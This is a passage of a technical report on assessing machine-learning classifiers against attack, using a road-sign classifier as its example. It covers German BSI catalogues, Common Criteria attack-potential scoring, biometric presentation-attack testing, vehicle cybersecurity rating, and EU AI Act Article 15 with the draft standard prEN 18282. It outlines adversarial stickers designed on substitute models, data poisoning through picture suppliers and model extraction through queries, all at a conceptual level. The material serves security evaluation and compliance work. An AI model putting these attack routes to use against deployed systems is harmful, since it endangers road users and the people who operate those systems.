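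*New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), by the security company usd, describes the finance criteria as linking procedural questions with technical tests. For a bank's fraud detector, for example, a procedural question might be who decides whether the detector stays in use after a bad test result, and how quickly. The matching technical test might use 1,000 known fraudulent transfers, of which the detector catches 900. The tester then changes only what a fraudster controls, such as the amount and the time of day, and not fixed features such as the age of the account. If the detector now catches only 540, the bank has a measurement that bears directly on an attack, and a reviewer can learn from the answer to the procedural question how the bank will act on it.

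A pixel-style bound would make little sense here, because a fraudster cannot change the account's age by two units but can easily change the amount by €2,000. The test therefore depends on a good description of the fraudster, as the road-sign tests depend on context C2.

usd notes that the BSI catalogue prescribes no specific methods or thresholds. This is consistent with d-fine's account if the listed methods are suggestions. The BSI says that meeting the criteria does not amount to compliance with the EU AI Act and is only a "possible contribution" to it.

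iason's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, another consultancy summary under the same title, says that the catalogue allows both self-assessment by a bank and external audit, and that an initial questionnaire adapts the evaluation to the system. A wrong answer in that questionnaire could remove a test that the system needs, so a reviewer should read the answers before the results. The finance criteria can produce better evidence about the model than AIC4 can, but possibly without external verification. An auditor at usd said in August 2025 that audits against the criteria were already under way in the financial sector, but did not say whether external auditors were carrying them out.

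### AIC4 since 2021

The BSI has not revised AIC4. It decided against an update because international work on test criteria and methods was still changing quickly, and it wanted AIC4 to contribute to that work.

AIC4 extends BSI's C5 catalogue and dates from 2021, when the current edition of C5 was *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020). Computer Weekly's *BSI C3A* reports that a new edition, C5:2026, came out in early April 2026. According to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*, it replaces the 2020 edition and includes a German interpretation of the EU's cloud certification scheme. heise online adds that many service providers must meet BSI's requirements by law. Those providers have a reason to move to the new C5, but AIC4 has not been updated to follow it. A writer who cites an AIC4 report should state which edition of C5 the auditor used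 and check that the references between AIC4 and that edition still match.

In July 2026 the BSI published a community draft, in German only, of a possible successor, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), with comments open until 31 August. usd's *A5* (2026) describes a framework for providers, operators and others responsible for AI systems, not restricted to cloud services. The audit method follows C5 and uses ISAE 3000, so A5 will probably keep the distinction between the design of controls at one date and their operation over a period.

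usd does not say that A5 will replace AIC4. The criteria published so far form a baseline module that does not depend on the technology or the application. Such a module could apply to the classifier in the car, which AIC4 cannot, but it is unlikely to say much about stickers on road signs. For those, the developer would still have to write a specific control and a specific test, and ask the auditor to check both.

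## Rating the strength of the attacker

A carmaker cannot learn from a clean audit report how much work an attacker would need to fool the sign classifier. Laboratories that evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls score that work as *attack potential*. They do this under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which independent laboratories, overseen by national bodies, test products against their makers' security claims. ISO/IEC 15408 contains the criteria, and ISO/IEC 18045 contains the method the laboratories follow.

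In May 2026, ISO (2026) replaced the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 18045, listed in the table near the start, with a fourth edition that makes the annex on vulnerability assessment normative (binding). The points and bands below come from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the scheme's own version of the method, where the same annex is only informative. A laboratory should take its values from the edition it works under. According to Common Criteria, the scheme also makes the latest errata mandatory.

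### Five factors

An evaluator rates five things about an attack:

- *Elapsed time* is the total time the attacker needs to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out.
- *Expertise* is general skill. A layman has no particular skill, a proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how to devise new attacks.
- *Knowledge of the target* concerns this particular product. It may be public, restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement), sensitive (confined to certain teams at the developer) or critical (known to a few individuals).
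- *Window of opportunity* is the access the attacker needs. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred samples.
- *Equipment* is standard if anyone can get it readily, specialised if getting it takes some effort, and bespoke if someone has to make it specially or controls its distribution.

| Factor | Points |
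|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
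| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The evaluator adds the five numbers. If the available window is too short for the attack to work, there is no number. For example, a device might change its secret key every week when the attack needs two weeks.

An attacker can often substitute one factor for another, such as using better equipment to save time. The evaluator then rates the combination with the lowest total value. Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a given technology.

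The sum also leaves out motivation, because it is difficult to derive the probability of an attack from motivation. The score therefore measures how hard an attack is, not how likely it is. An attack that takes a layman an afternoon may never happen because nobody gains from it.

### From points to a verdict

A product's maker chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis in advance, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The level sets how thoroughly the evaluator searches for weaknesses and how strong an attacker the product must resist.

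| Level | How the evaluator searches | Attacker the product must resist | The product fails if a successful attack scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN.1 | Public sources | Basic | 9 or less |
| VAN.2 | Adds an unstructured analysis of the design | Basic | 9 or less |
| VAN.3 | Focuses on areas of concern | Enhanced-Basic | 13 or less |
| VAN.4 | Follows a method set beforehand | Moderate | 19 or less |
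| VAN.5 | Follows a method set beforehand | High | 24 or less |

A single successful attack rated below the threshold fails the product. If an attack rated above it succeeds, the evaluator reports a *residual vulnerability* but does not fail the product.

The method's own example is a terminal with a four-digit pass number. After the rules against repeated digits and simple sequences, 5,026 numbers remain, and a lock limits an attacker to about 60 guesses an hour. Finding the right one takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman with public knowledge and standard equipment can manage that. (The example gives a total of 1 and calls the attack too easy for even a Basic rating. By the table, the time and the easy access give one point each, and the Basic band starts at 0, so the text needs correcting.)

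At VAN.1 and VAN.2, the scheme does not expect the evaluator's general knowledge to extend to particular conference papers, but from VAN.3 upwards the search of public information should include conference proceedings and theses. This difference is important for machine learning because most attacks on image classifiers first appeared in those sources. A classifier could pass VAN.2 because its evaluator had never come across the research on altered road signs.

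### Rating a sticker

A simpler version of the attack traced through ATLAS does not use the stolen training pictures. The attacker downloads the public network named in the developer's paper, trains a substitute on ordinary photographs of road signs, designs and prints a sticker, and tries variants in front of a car.

All of this takes about four weeks, which scores 4. Running published attack tools takes proficient expertise, which scores 3. The knowledge is public and the equipment is a computer and a colour printer, so both score 0. The attacker needs the car for less than a day (about 17 hours for 1,000 tries), which scores 1. The total is 8, so a basic attacker can carry out this attack, and the classifier fails at every level, including VAN.1.

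Other routes to the same misread sign score differently:

| Route | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker designed on a substitute | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | Basic |
| Sticker that needs the classifier's secret parameters | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 15 | Moderate |
| Sticker designed after reading the parameters out of the car's computer | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | Moderate |
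| Ready-made sticker design from the internet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Basic |

If only the second and third routes worked, the classifier would pass VAN.3 and fail VAN.4. But the attacker can choose any route that works, so the result depends on the lowest-scoring one. An assessor can keep track of the routes with an *attack tree*, a diagram with the attacker's aim at the top and the alternative ways of reaching it underneath. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2023) proposes such trees for measuring the risk of evasion and cites autonomous vehicles as part of its motivation.

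Small judgements can change the rating. If the first route takes five weeks, time scores 7 and the total is 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. But the method lets the evaluator use an intermediate value when a factor falls near the boundary between two scores, and with a 5 for time the total is 9, which is still Basic. Two honest laboratories could therefore disagree about whether the classifier meets VAN.1.

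A sticker designed on a substitute model may also fail to fool the real classifier. The table of points does not include luck, but an evaluator may cite reliance on an unlikely event as a reason for a different rating. If one design in ten fools the real classifier, the attacker can print ten, so luck hardly matters unless the attacker has only one chance.

### Where the scheme fits machine learning badly

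The evaluator first needs to know what counts as a successful attack. This is usually clear for a smart card, because the attacker either has the secret key or does not, but it is not clear for the sign classifier. Putting a black bag over a stop sign costs almost nothing and makes the car miss the sign, so no classifier could pass if that counted. The developer therefore has to state the requirement more narrowly, for example that the classifier reads every sign a driver can still read. An attack may also work only some of the time. If a sticker works on 4% of passing cars, someone must have decided beforehand whether the classifier has failed.

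HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a software library for robustness tests, gives the size of the perturbation and the number of queries as examples of attack effort. Neither is effort in the Common Criteria sense. PGD with ε = 2 and PGD with ε = 8 take the same time, skill and equipment, so they get the same score, even though the second is much more likely to succeed. The description of the attack therefore has to state ε, because the score does not reflect it.

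The number of queries an attack needs is useful only once the evaluator has converted it into time. A defence that raises that number from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about six days for an attacker who gets one result a minute by watching a dashboard, but only 15 minutes on an online service that accepts ten pictures a second.

Secrecy also protects a system less than the table suggests. A developer who keeps the design confidential gains points for knowledge, and seven points are enough to move the sticker's rating from Basic to Moderate. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) quotes earlier research that an attacker who can query the system and see its answers needs no substantial knowledge of the algorithm or its training data. In special cases an attacker can even rebuild the model to machine precision from those answers. Before awarding seven points for secret parameters, an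 evaluator should therefore try the attack through a substitute model.

The scheme assumes that identifying a weakness produces a step-by-step script that works on other copies of the product, and the score covers the whole effort, from the first idea to the successful attack. With the sticker, only the first attacker has to make most of that effort. Once the design is on the internet, the same attack scores 1, as in the last row of the table. Ordinary software flaws also become easier to exploit once an attack is published, but a software maker can often repair the one line of code at fault. A developer who retrains the classifier against one sticker has no assurance that the next sticker will fail. Reporting two scores, one for designing the attack and one for repeating it, would be more informative.

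Poisoning hardly fits the table. Suppose an attacker spends three days preparing 300 pictures for one of the developer's suppliers, and the classifier goes on sale two years later. The attacker is proficient (3) and needs restricted knowledge of who supplies the developer (3), an easy window of opportunity (1) and standard equipment (0). An evaluator who counts the three working days adds 1 and gets 8, which is Basic. One who counts the two years adds 19 and gets 26, which is beyond High. The definition refers to the time the attacker takes and the effort the attacker sustains, which favours the first reading. On either reading, the window of opportunity is hard to rate because it concerns access to the product, which did not exist at the time of the attack.

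The Common Criteria deal with tampering before delivery mainly by inspecting the developer's site and procedures. In one example from the method, the evaluators judge whether the fence around the premises is high enough. The picture suppliers are not on those premises, so inspecting the site would not cover them. For goal G3, a count of the pictures each supplier can add, as in the certified defence described earlier, is more useful than attack points.

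Finally, software now reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs, both of which the scheme counts in its rating. The announcement of a 2026 talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, reports that attackers use AI to compare a flawed program with its patched version and find new vulnerabilities within minutes. Another session at the 2026 conference, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, asked whether it still makes sense to approach certification in the same way now that AI agents have arrived.

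Neither abstract concerns stickers, but an agent that could design one could change the score. If a layman could get the sticker from an agent in a day, the four points for time and the three for expertise would disappear. The method already allows for freely distributed tools reducing the skill an attacker needs. If only a few organisations could use the agent, it would count as bespoke equipment, which adds seven points, and the total would be 8 again. The rating would then depend on who can get the agent, which can change overnight.

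### Proposals to adapt the scheme

The scheme has already made room for one technology with its own rules. The candidate version of the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, ENISA's *Candidate scheme EUCC*, has a separate annex on applying attack potential to smart cards and similar devices. (ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.)

The corresponding project for AI is ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology". According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the announcement of a talk on 1 October, the project grew out of conference talks in 2024 and 2025 and was approved in 2025 with the support of eight national standards bodies. Approval only starts the drafting, so an assurance case cannot cite the standard yet. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), from the same week, proposes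 a Common Criteria evaluation for AI systems of any type. A *protection profile* is a reusable set of security requirements for a class of products, so with one for AI, developers would not each have to write their own.

Others have built similar ratings without the certification process. *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper by the French AI association Hub France IA, rates the "technical ease" of attacks using time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access, which correspond closely to the five factors. It rates impact separately. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, criticize existing evaluations of attacks on machine learning for concentrating on technical robustness and overlooking real-world factors. The sticker example supports their point, because the classifier's PGD score is the same whether the attacker needs a public network or a stolen one.

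Until one of these becomes a recognised method, a developer who wants a rating has to agree with the laboratory on the adjustments and write them into the case. The road-sign example most needs a definition of success, a rule for counting time in poisoning attacks, and a separate score for repeating an attack.

### Fake fingers and fake faces

The closest working precedent is the testing of fingerprint readers and face recognition against fakes. Like the sign classifier, these systems make decisions from sensor data, have an error rate even without an attacker, and can be attacked with physical objects. Testers call the use of a fake finger, photograph or mask against these systems a *presentation attack*.

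ISO/IEC 19989 adds such tests to the Common Criteria. Its first part, ISO (2020), is a framework that specifies extra evaluation activities for recognition performance and the detection of fakes. The third part, ISO (2020), covers detection in detail. It separates functional tests, which check that the product does what its maker specified, from vulnerability assessment, in which the evaluator acts as the attacker.

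Busch (2017), in *Standardisation on PAD*, sets out the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for measuring detection. Its most useful idea is the *species*, a class of fakes that share a production method but copy different people. Gelatine fingers cast from 20 people's prints would be one species, and silicone fingers another. Testers measure two error rates:

- the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine;
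- the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks.

The second rate is needed because a reader could stop every fake by rejecting every finger. The equivalent for the sign classifier is its error rate on ordinary signs.

One version of the first rate accounts for the attacker's strength. It appears in a list of abbreviations on a Czech standards portal, Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, as the error rate "at the given attack potential". A tester can therefore report how often fakes of a certain difficulty succeed, not merely that some fake succeeded.

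The same approach would work for road signs. Suppose a laboratory tests three species of altered sign, each on 300 approaches by a car:

| Species | Attack potential | Misread signs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips of black tape | 2 | 3 of 300 | 1% |
| Printed sticker designed on a substitute | 8 | 105 of 300 | 35% |
| Pattern projected onto the sign at night | 12 | 12 of 300 | 4% |

The average rate over all 900 approaches is about 13%, but an attacker who can mount a 12-point attack will not choose one at random. For attackers up to Enhanced-Basic, the relevant figure is the worst rate within their reach, 35%. That rate comes from the sticker, which shows that a more difficult attack isn't always more effective.

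The Spanish National Cryptologic Centre and a research group at the Autonomous University of Madrid wrote a supporting document for Common Criteria with guidelines and worked examples for rating attacks on biometric devices. Such examples reduce disagreement between laboratories over borderline scores, and nothing comparable exists yet for road signs.

A laboratory can keep a stock of gelatine fingers because they look much the same whichever reader they are for. The precedent is limited because an attacker computes an adversarial sticker for a particular classifier, so testing this year's model with last year's stickers reveals little about its resistance to attack. Testers therefore have to define a species of sticker by how they design it (for instance, "PGD on a substitute network, printed on vinyl") and design new stickers for each version of the classifier.

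Biometric standards also separate two attack routes that robustness tests often confuse. The ballot text of ISO's planned specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* covers attacks that feed false data into the system, and leaves presentation attacks, which go through the sensor, to ISO/IEC 30107. A PGD test on digital pictures resembles an injection attack, whereas the road-sign attacker has to work through the camera. A laboratory that rates a digital PGD attack at 7 points should therefore not assume that a sticker with the same effect would take as little effort.

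### Attack feasibility in vehicles

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, requires a rating of how feasible each attack path is, from very low to high. One of its rating methods uses attack potential. The manual for a modelling tool from the software company No Magic shows this method with columns for elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the item or component, window of opportunity and equipment.

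The scales run in opposite directions. A high attack potential means the attack is hard, while a high attack feasibility means it is easy. The sticker designed on a substitute has a low attack potential and would count as highly feasible. A reader who finds "high" in a report needs to know which scale the report uses.

A Common Criteria evaluator uses the score to decide whether a product passes, whereas a team following ISO/SAE 21434 combines feasibility with the impact of the attack to estimate a risk, then decides what to do about it. Missing a stop sign has a severe impact, so even a fairly difficult attack might justify a second source of information such as a map. The carmaker could accept the risk of the same attack on the speed-limit display, because the driver can still see the sign.

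The two ratings complement each other because the Common Criteria leave the risk assessment outside their scope and use its result as an input. A carmaker could use its vehicle analysis to decide that the classifier has to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers, and then ask a laboratory to test it at VAN.3.

### Resists attackers up to this level

The claim that such an evaluation supports has this form:

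- Goal: The sign classifier, as installed in the car, resists evasion by attackers with up to Enhanced-Basic attack potential.
- Context: The classifier file with the published hash, and the car's camera, detector and software.
- Context: The definition of a successful attack, including the share of approaches on which the car misreads the sign.
- Context: The edition of ISO/IEC 18045, and every adjustment to the table of points.
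- Assumption: No working sticker design for this classifier is public.
- Solution: The laboratory's report, with the attacks it tried and the five ratings for each one that succeeded.

This claim is closer to G2 than any process claim from an ETSI conformity assessment, because somebody has attacked the product itself. It is also easier to compare with the threat model than a robust accuracy figure. The description of the attacker in Context C2 could include a limit of 13 points, and a reviewer could check whether the carmaker's risk analysis justifies that limit.

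The evidence has to show that the evaluator searched seriously for vulnerabilities. The method requires the evaluator to describe each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it, and to report every exploitable and residual vulnerability with its source and ratings. For the classifier, the reviewer should look for at least one attack through a substitute model, one adaptive attack and one attack using a printed sticker. At VAN.3 the evaluator does not have to test attacks that need more than Enhanced-Basic potential, so a lack of findings about stronger attackers is not evidence that the classifier resists them.

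Two weaknesses can also be worse together than their separate scores suggest. Suppose reading the parameters out of the car's computer scores 15, and so does a sticker attack that needs them. Once one attacker has published the parameters, knowledge of them counts as public and the sticker attack scores 8. The evaluator has to consider such combinations, and the developer should list them as possible defeaters.

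The assumption that no design is public is the first to go out of date. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass between the evaluator's search and the last version of the evaluation's technical report. That rule covers the weeks before a certificate is issued, but a car may use the classifier for ten years afterwards. During that time, the carmaker needs someone to repeat the search and rate the known attacks again at current prices.

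## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and its draft harmonised standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, makes resistance to attack a legal duty for *high-risk* AI systems. The Act identifies these systems by product and by use.

### Which sign readers the article covers

Article 15 mostly does not apply to the classifier inside the car. The EU law on approving motor vehicles is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 15 is not among them. According to its recitals, the sector laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15. Carmakers can therefore expect similar duties under vehicle law, but the recitals give no date.

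The same classifier can fall under Article 15 directly in another use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the management of road traffic. For example, a private motorway company might install the classifier in cameras at roadworks to read temporary speed-limit signs, and show drivers the resulting limit on overhead displays. One altered sign could then mislead every driver on that stretch. Article 15 puts the duties on the *provider*, which here is the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

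Those duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Without the Omnibus, the Annex III duties would already apply.

A provider that sells the first unit of a system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. (Legal 500 notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities.) This rule can discourage security fixes. A provider that learns in 2028 that a sticker fools its classifier can leave the classifier alone and stay exempt. If it retrains the classifier, an authority may treat that as a significant change, and every requirement for high-risk systems would then apply. An assurance case for such a system should state when the first unit went on sale and what has changed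 since.

### Errors in paragraph 4, attackers in paragraph 5

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text, which has five paragraphs:

| Paragraph | Duty | Who must act | Words that leave room for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep to it throughout the life of the system | Provider | "appropriate level" |
| 2 | Encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement | Commission | "as appropriate" |
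| 3 | Declare the accuracy and its metrics in the instructions for use | Provider | "relevant" metrics |
| 4 | Make the system resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Provider | "as resilient as possible" |
| 5 | Make the system resilient to third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | Provider | "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks"; "where appropriate" |

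Suppose a football fan puts a club badge on a temporary 60 speed-limit sign, and the classifier reads it as 80. The mistake belongs under Article 15(4) because nobody meant to attack the system. If somebody designs a sticker to cause the same misreading, Article 15(5) applies. The camera might record nearly the same picture in both cases, but the provider needs different evidence for each. Testing a sample of signs with badges, dirt or snow on them is enough for the first case, but for the second the provider has to search for stickers that cause a misreading.

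Paragraph 4 also suggests redundancy, which works against both. If the displays checked each reading against the company's roadworks plan, a wrong reading would show up whether a fan or an attacker had caused it.

Researchers tend to treat resistance to attack as part of robustness, while the Act treats it as cybersecurity. The legal paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to work as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately interfere with it. Article 15(5) mentions only "unauthorised third parties". It is unclear whether that phrase covers a motorway employee who tampers with a sign, or a supplier who has permission to deliver pictures but delivers poisoned ones. Paragraph 5 also lists data poisoning without specifying who does it, which favours including the supplier. A careful provider would include both people in its threat model and leave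 the legal question open.

Paragraph 5 lists adversarial examples under "AI specific vulnerabilities". ETSI's problem statement described a classifier that misreads an altered sign as behaving as it should, but a provider cannot avoid the duty by arguing on that basis that there is nothing to fix.

### What "appropriate" has to cover

The word "appropriate" limits the duties in different ways. In paragraph 1 it applies to the level, so a classifier that sorts holiday photographs of road signs could be much weaker than one that controls overhead displays. In paragraph 5 it ties the technical solutions to the circumstances and the risks. The phrase "where appropriate" qualifies the list of measures against particular attacks. A provider that takes every training picture itself might argue that it needs no measures against poisoned deliveries, but one that buys pictures from 20 suppliers could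 hardly do so.

The opening sentence of Article 15(5) states that high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against attempts to alter their outputs, with no explicit limit on that duty. On its own, it could mean that a single successful attack, such as a sticker that fools a classifier, puts the provider in breach. The sentences that follow support a narrower reading, in which the provider must take proportionate measures and a successful attack is only evidence that those measures may have been inadequate. The narrower reading seems more sensible because no known classifier resists every attack, but it makes the assurance argument depend mainly on the provider's reasons for considering its measures proportionate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

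Paragraph 2 offers little help for now. It requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics, but it sets no deadline and doesn't mention cybersecurity.

The declaration in paragraph 3 covers only accuracy, so a provider could state 98% accuracy in the instructions for use even if the classifier correctly identifies only 40% of attacked signs. Article 13(3) closes part of this gap. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), it requires the same instructions to give information about robustness and cybersecurity, including their limitations.

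### The presumption, and the argument without it

A harmonised standard can spare the provider some of this reasoning. Once the Commission has cited one in the Official Journal, a system that conforms with it benefits from the presumption of conformity described earlier, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. The one standard cited so far, EN 18286, supports Article 17, according to Arthur Cox, so it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

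An authority can rebut the presumption. Suppose a newspaper publishes a video in 2029 of a sticker that makes the overhead displays show 100 in a 60 zone. A provider that followed a cited standard can present its conformity records, and the authority then has to show that the system still falls short of Article 15. The presumption assigns the burden of proof but gives no information about the classifier, so in an assurance case it supports the claim "the law presumes conformity with paragraph 5" and adds no support for G2.

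Without a cited standard, the provider has to argue from the text of the article. For paragraph 5 it would need at least these claims:

- The provider has correctly identified the circumstances in which the system operates, and the risks.
- For each type of attack that paragraph 5 names, the provider has taken measures or has shown that none is appropriate.
- The measures work to a stated level in the system as installed.
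- That level is appropriate to the risks.

Attack logs, proofs and supplier records can support the claim that the measures work. The provider has to justify separately the claim that the level of robustness and cybersecurity is appropriate. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance* builds an argument of this kind for language models in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with claims and evidence about defences.

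Outside biometrics, the provider of an Annex III system normally assesses its own conformity. The provider has good reason to write out its assurance argument in full, because the first outsider to examine the argument may be an authority investigating an incident years after the people who wrote it have moved to other jobs.

The Commission can also adopt *common specifications*, which give a presumption too. Another route, set out in both the AI Act and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, concerns products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting those of Article 15, but only as far as its EU declaration of conformity covers them. A reviewer should read the declaration closely, because useful measures such as encrypted connections and regular software updates do not protect against a sticker designed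 to fool the model.

### A draft standard for paragraph 5

prEN 18282 is the candidate standard for paragraph 5. Its free sample contains the introduction, the scope, most of the definitions and the contents list. It gives only titles and page numbers for clauses 4 to 12, which hold nearly all the requirements. The German edition of the CEN-CENELEC draft costs from €149.80.

The clause titles closely follow the wording of paragraph 5. A provider describes the relevant circumstances, including the assets to protect (clause 6), identifies vulnerabilities (clause 7) and threats (clause 8), and determines which risks are relevant (clause 9). Clause 10 covers measures for five types of weakness or attack (data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws). Each type has a subclause for each of the Act's five verbs, 25 in all. Clause 11 covers testing, and clause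 12 covers documentation.

CEN-CENELEC defines "detect" as a measure to identify attacks or attempts, and "control" as one to limit, contain or manage the consequences over time. The following measures illustrate how the headings might apply to the motorway system and do not come from the draft.

| | Data poisoning | Model poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Limit the pictures any one supplier can add | Use a pretrained network only from a known source, with a matching hash | Train on attacked pictures |
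| Detect | Look for bursts of near-identical pictures | Search the network for triggers | Compare each reading with the roadworks plan |
| Respond | Suspend the supplier and stop retraining | Withdraw the classifier file | Show the planned limit and send someone to look |
| Resolve | Remove the supplier's pictures and retrain | Start again from a clean network | Replace the sign and retrain with similar stickers |
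| Control | Let models trained on separate data vote | Require a second source for every reading | Never raise a limit without a person's approval |

The measures in the bottom row may be the most useful for safety, because they still help after the attacker has fooled the classifier. A robust accuracy score would not reflect most of them.

By the page numbers in the CEN-CENELEC contents list, clause 10, on measures, runs to about twelve pages, and clause 11, on testing, to fewer than four. The subclause on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge starts on page 38 along with three others, so it can hardly be longer than a few paragraphs. It might require the tester to state whether the attacker can see the network's parameters, but it is too short to include a catalogue of attacks like the list of 20 techniques in ETSI's testing report.

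The draft also has no normative references (documents that a user must apply to conform). A provider could therefore conform to prEN 18282 without using ISO/IEC 24029, the NIST taxonomy or ETSI's EN 304 223. This avoids the problem ETSI had with its 21 compulsory documents, but the test methods must then come from the draft's own four pages or from the provider.

The scope of prEN 18282 excludes ordinary cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC leaves steps such as the stolen password in the ATLAS example to other standards, so a presumption of conformity based on prEN 18282 alone would probably not cover all of Article 15(5).

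According to its catalogue entry, the draft was submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and is forecast to be published on 12 January 2027. The entry does not give the result of the enquiry. If CEN-CENELEC publishes the standard on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have less than eleven months before their duties begin, and part of that time will pass before the Commission can cite it.

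### Small perturbations and stickers

CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The draft's example is artificial noise added to an image.

The definition does not specify how to measure size, so a provider could defend calling a sticker small or not small. The sticker in the earlier calculations covers only about 2.4% of the picture, but it lies far outside the two-step neighbourhood in the formal proofs.

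*Model evasion* is defined much more widely, as an attack in which the attacker can alter the system's correct behaviour on a specific input or class of inputs, whatever the size of the change. This clearly covers a sticker and a fake sign on a new pole, even though the fake sign is not a perturbation of anything.

The difference could affect what a provider has to test. The subclause on measures is titled "Adversarial attacks or model evasion", so it should cover stickers. The testing clause uses only "Adversarial testing" and "adversarial attacks", and according to a note to the definitions, adversarial attacks rely on adversarial examples. On this reading, a provider could run PGD with changes limited to two brightness steps, find no failure, and argue that it has no duty to test stickers. The text of clause 11 may rule this out, for example in the part on red-team testing. If it does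 not, the provider would still have to make its own argument about stickers, because paragraph 5 covers all "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" and the presumption of conformity extends only as far as the standard does.

An assurance case can avoid the problem by using the Act's wording in its goals and listing the alterations tested, with their sizes.

Other definitions overlap in ways that matter less. Evasion as defined would include a backdoor, since a backdoor also alters behaviour on a class of inputs. The draft's definition of data poisoning extends to data the trained model uses during inference, which can include sensor data, so an altered road sign could count as both evasion and poisoning. A note also equates data poisoning with "data manipulation" in ISO/IEC 19761, but that standard is about measuring the size of software, and its term has nothing to do with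 attacks. A provider who lists each attack under only one heading should explain the choice, so that a reviewer can check that no attack has been left out.

### Justified alternatives

The introduction to prEN 18282 sets out four principles for interpreting the document. Under Principle 3, if a particular technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. Principle 4 states that the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

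The disclaimer agrees with what is known about attacks on classifiers. The permission to use alternatives is also reasonable, because a verifier that works on a small image classifier, for example, may be useless for a large language model. But Principle 3 could allow a provider to replace a demanding technique with an easier one. Suppose the motorway provider finds adversarial training too demanding and relies on a query limit instead, which helps as little against stickers here as it did for the online sign service. Whether the provider has conformed then depends on the quality of its written justification, so a reviewer should read that first.

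The legal weight of the principles is uncertain. Drafting rules normally keep requirements out of the introduction to a standard, but CEN-CENELEC writes that the document "needs to be interpreted and applied" in accordance with them. A provider who wants to rely on Principle 3 would be safer if the numbered clauses permitted the alternative.

### Where robustness has gone

Paragraph 4, on errors and faults, is the business of a different series, the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229. The series originally had two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. CEN-CENELEC has since split it into five:

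| Part | Subject | Evidence of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft submitted to enquiry in 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency, according to its abstract | The German project page still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" |
| 3 | Human oversight | Separate entry, prEN 18229-3 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Separate entry, prEN 18229-4 |
| 5 | Robustness | German project begun on 4 August 2026 |

DIN, the German standards body, lists no draft yet on its page for Part 5 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*. It lists Part 2 as starting in September 2025, with a draft dated January 2027, about 16 months later. If Part 5 takes as long, its draft will appear around December 2027, the month in which the Annex III duties begin. The draft could appear sooner, because the committee had already been working on robustness under the old Part 2. Still, a provider of the motorway system should plan to argue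 compliance with paragraph 4 without a harmonised standard.

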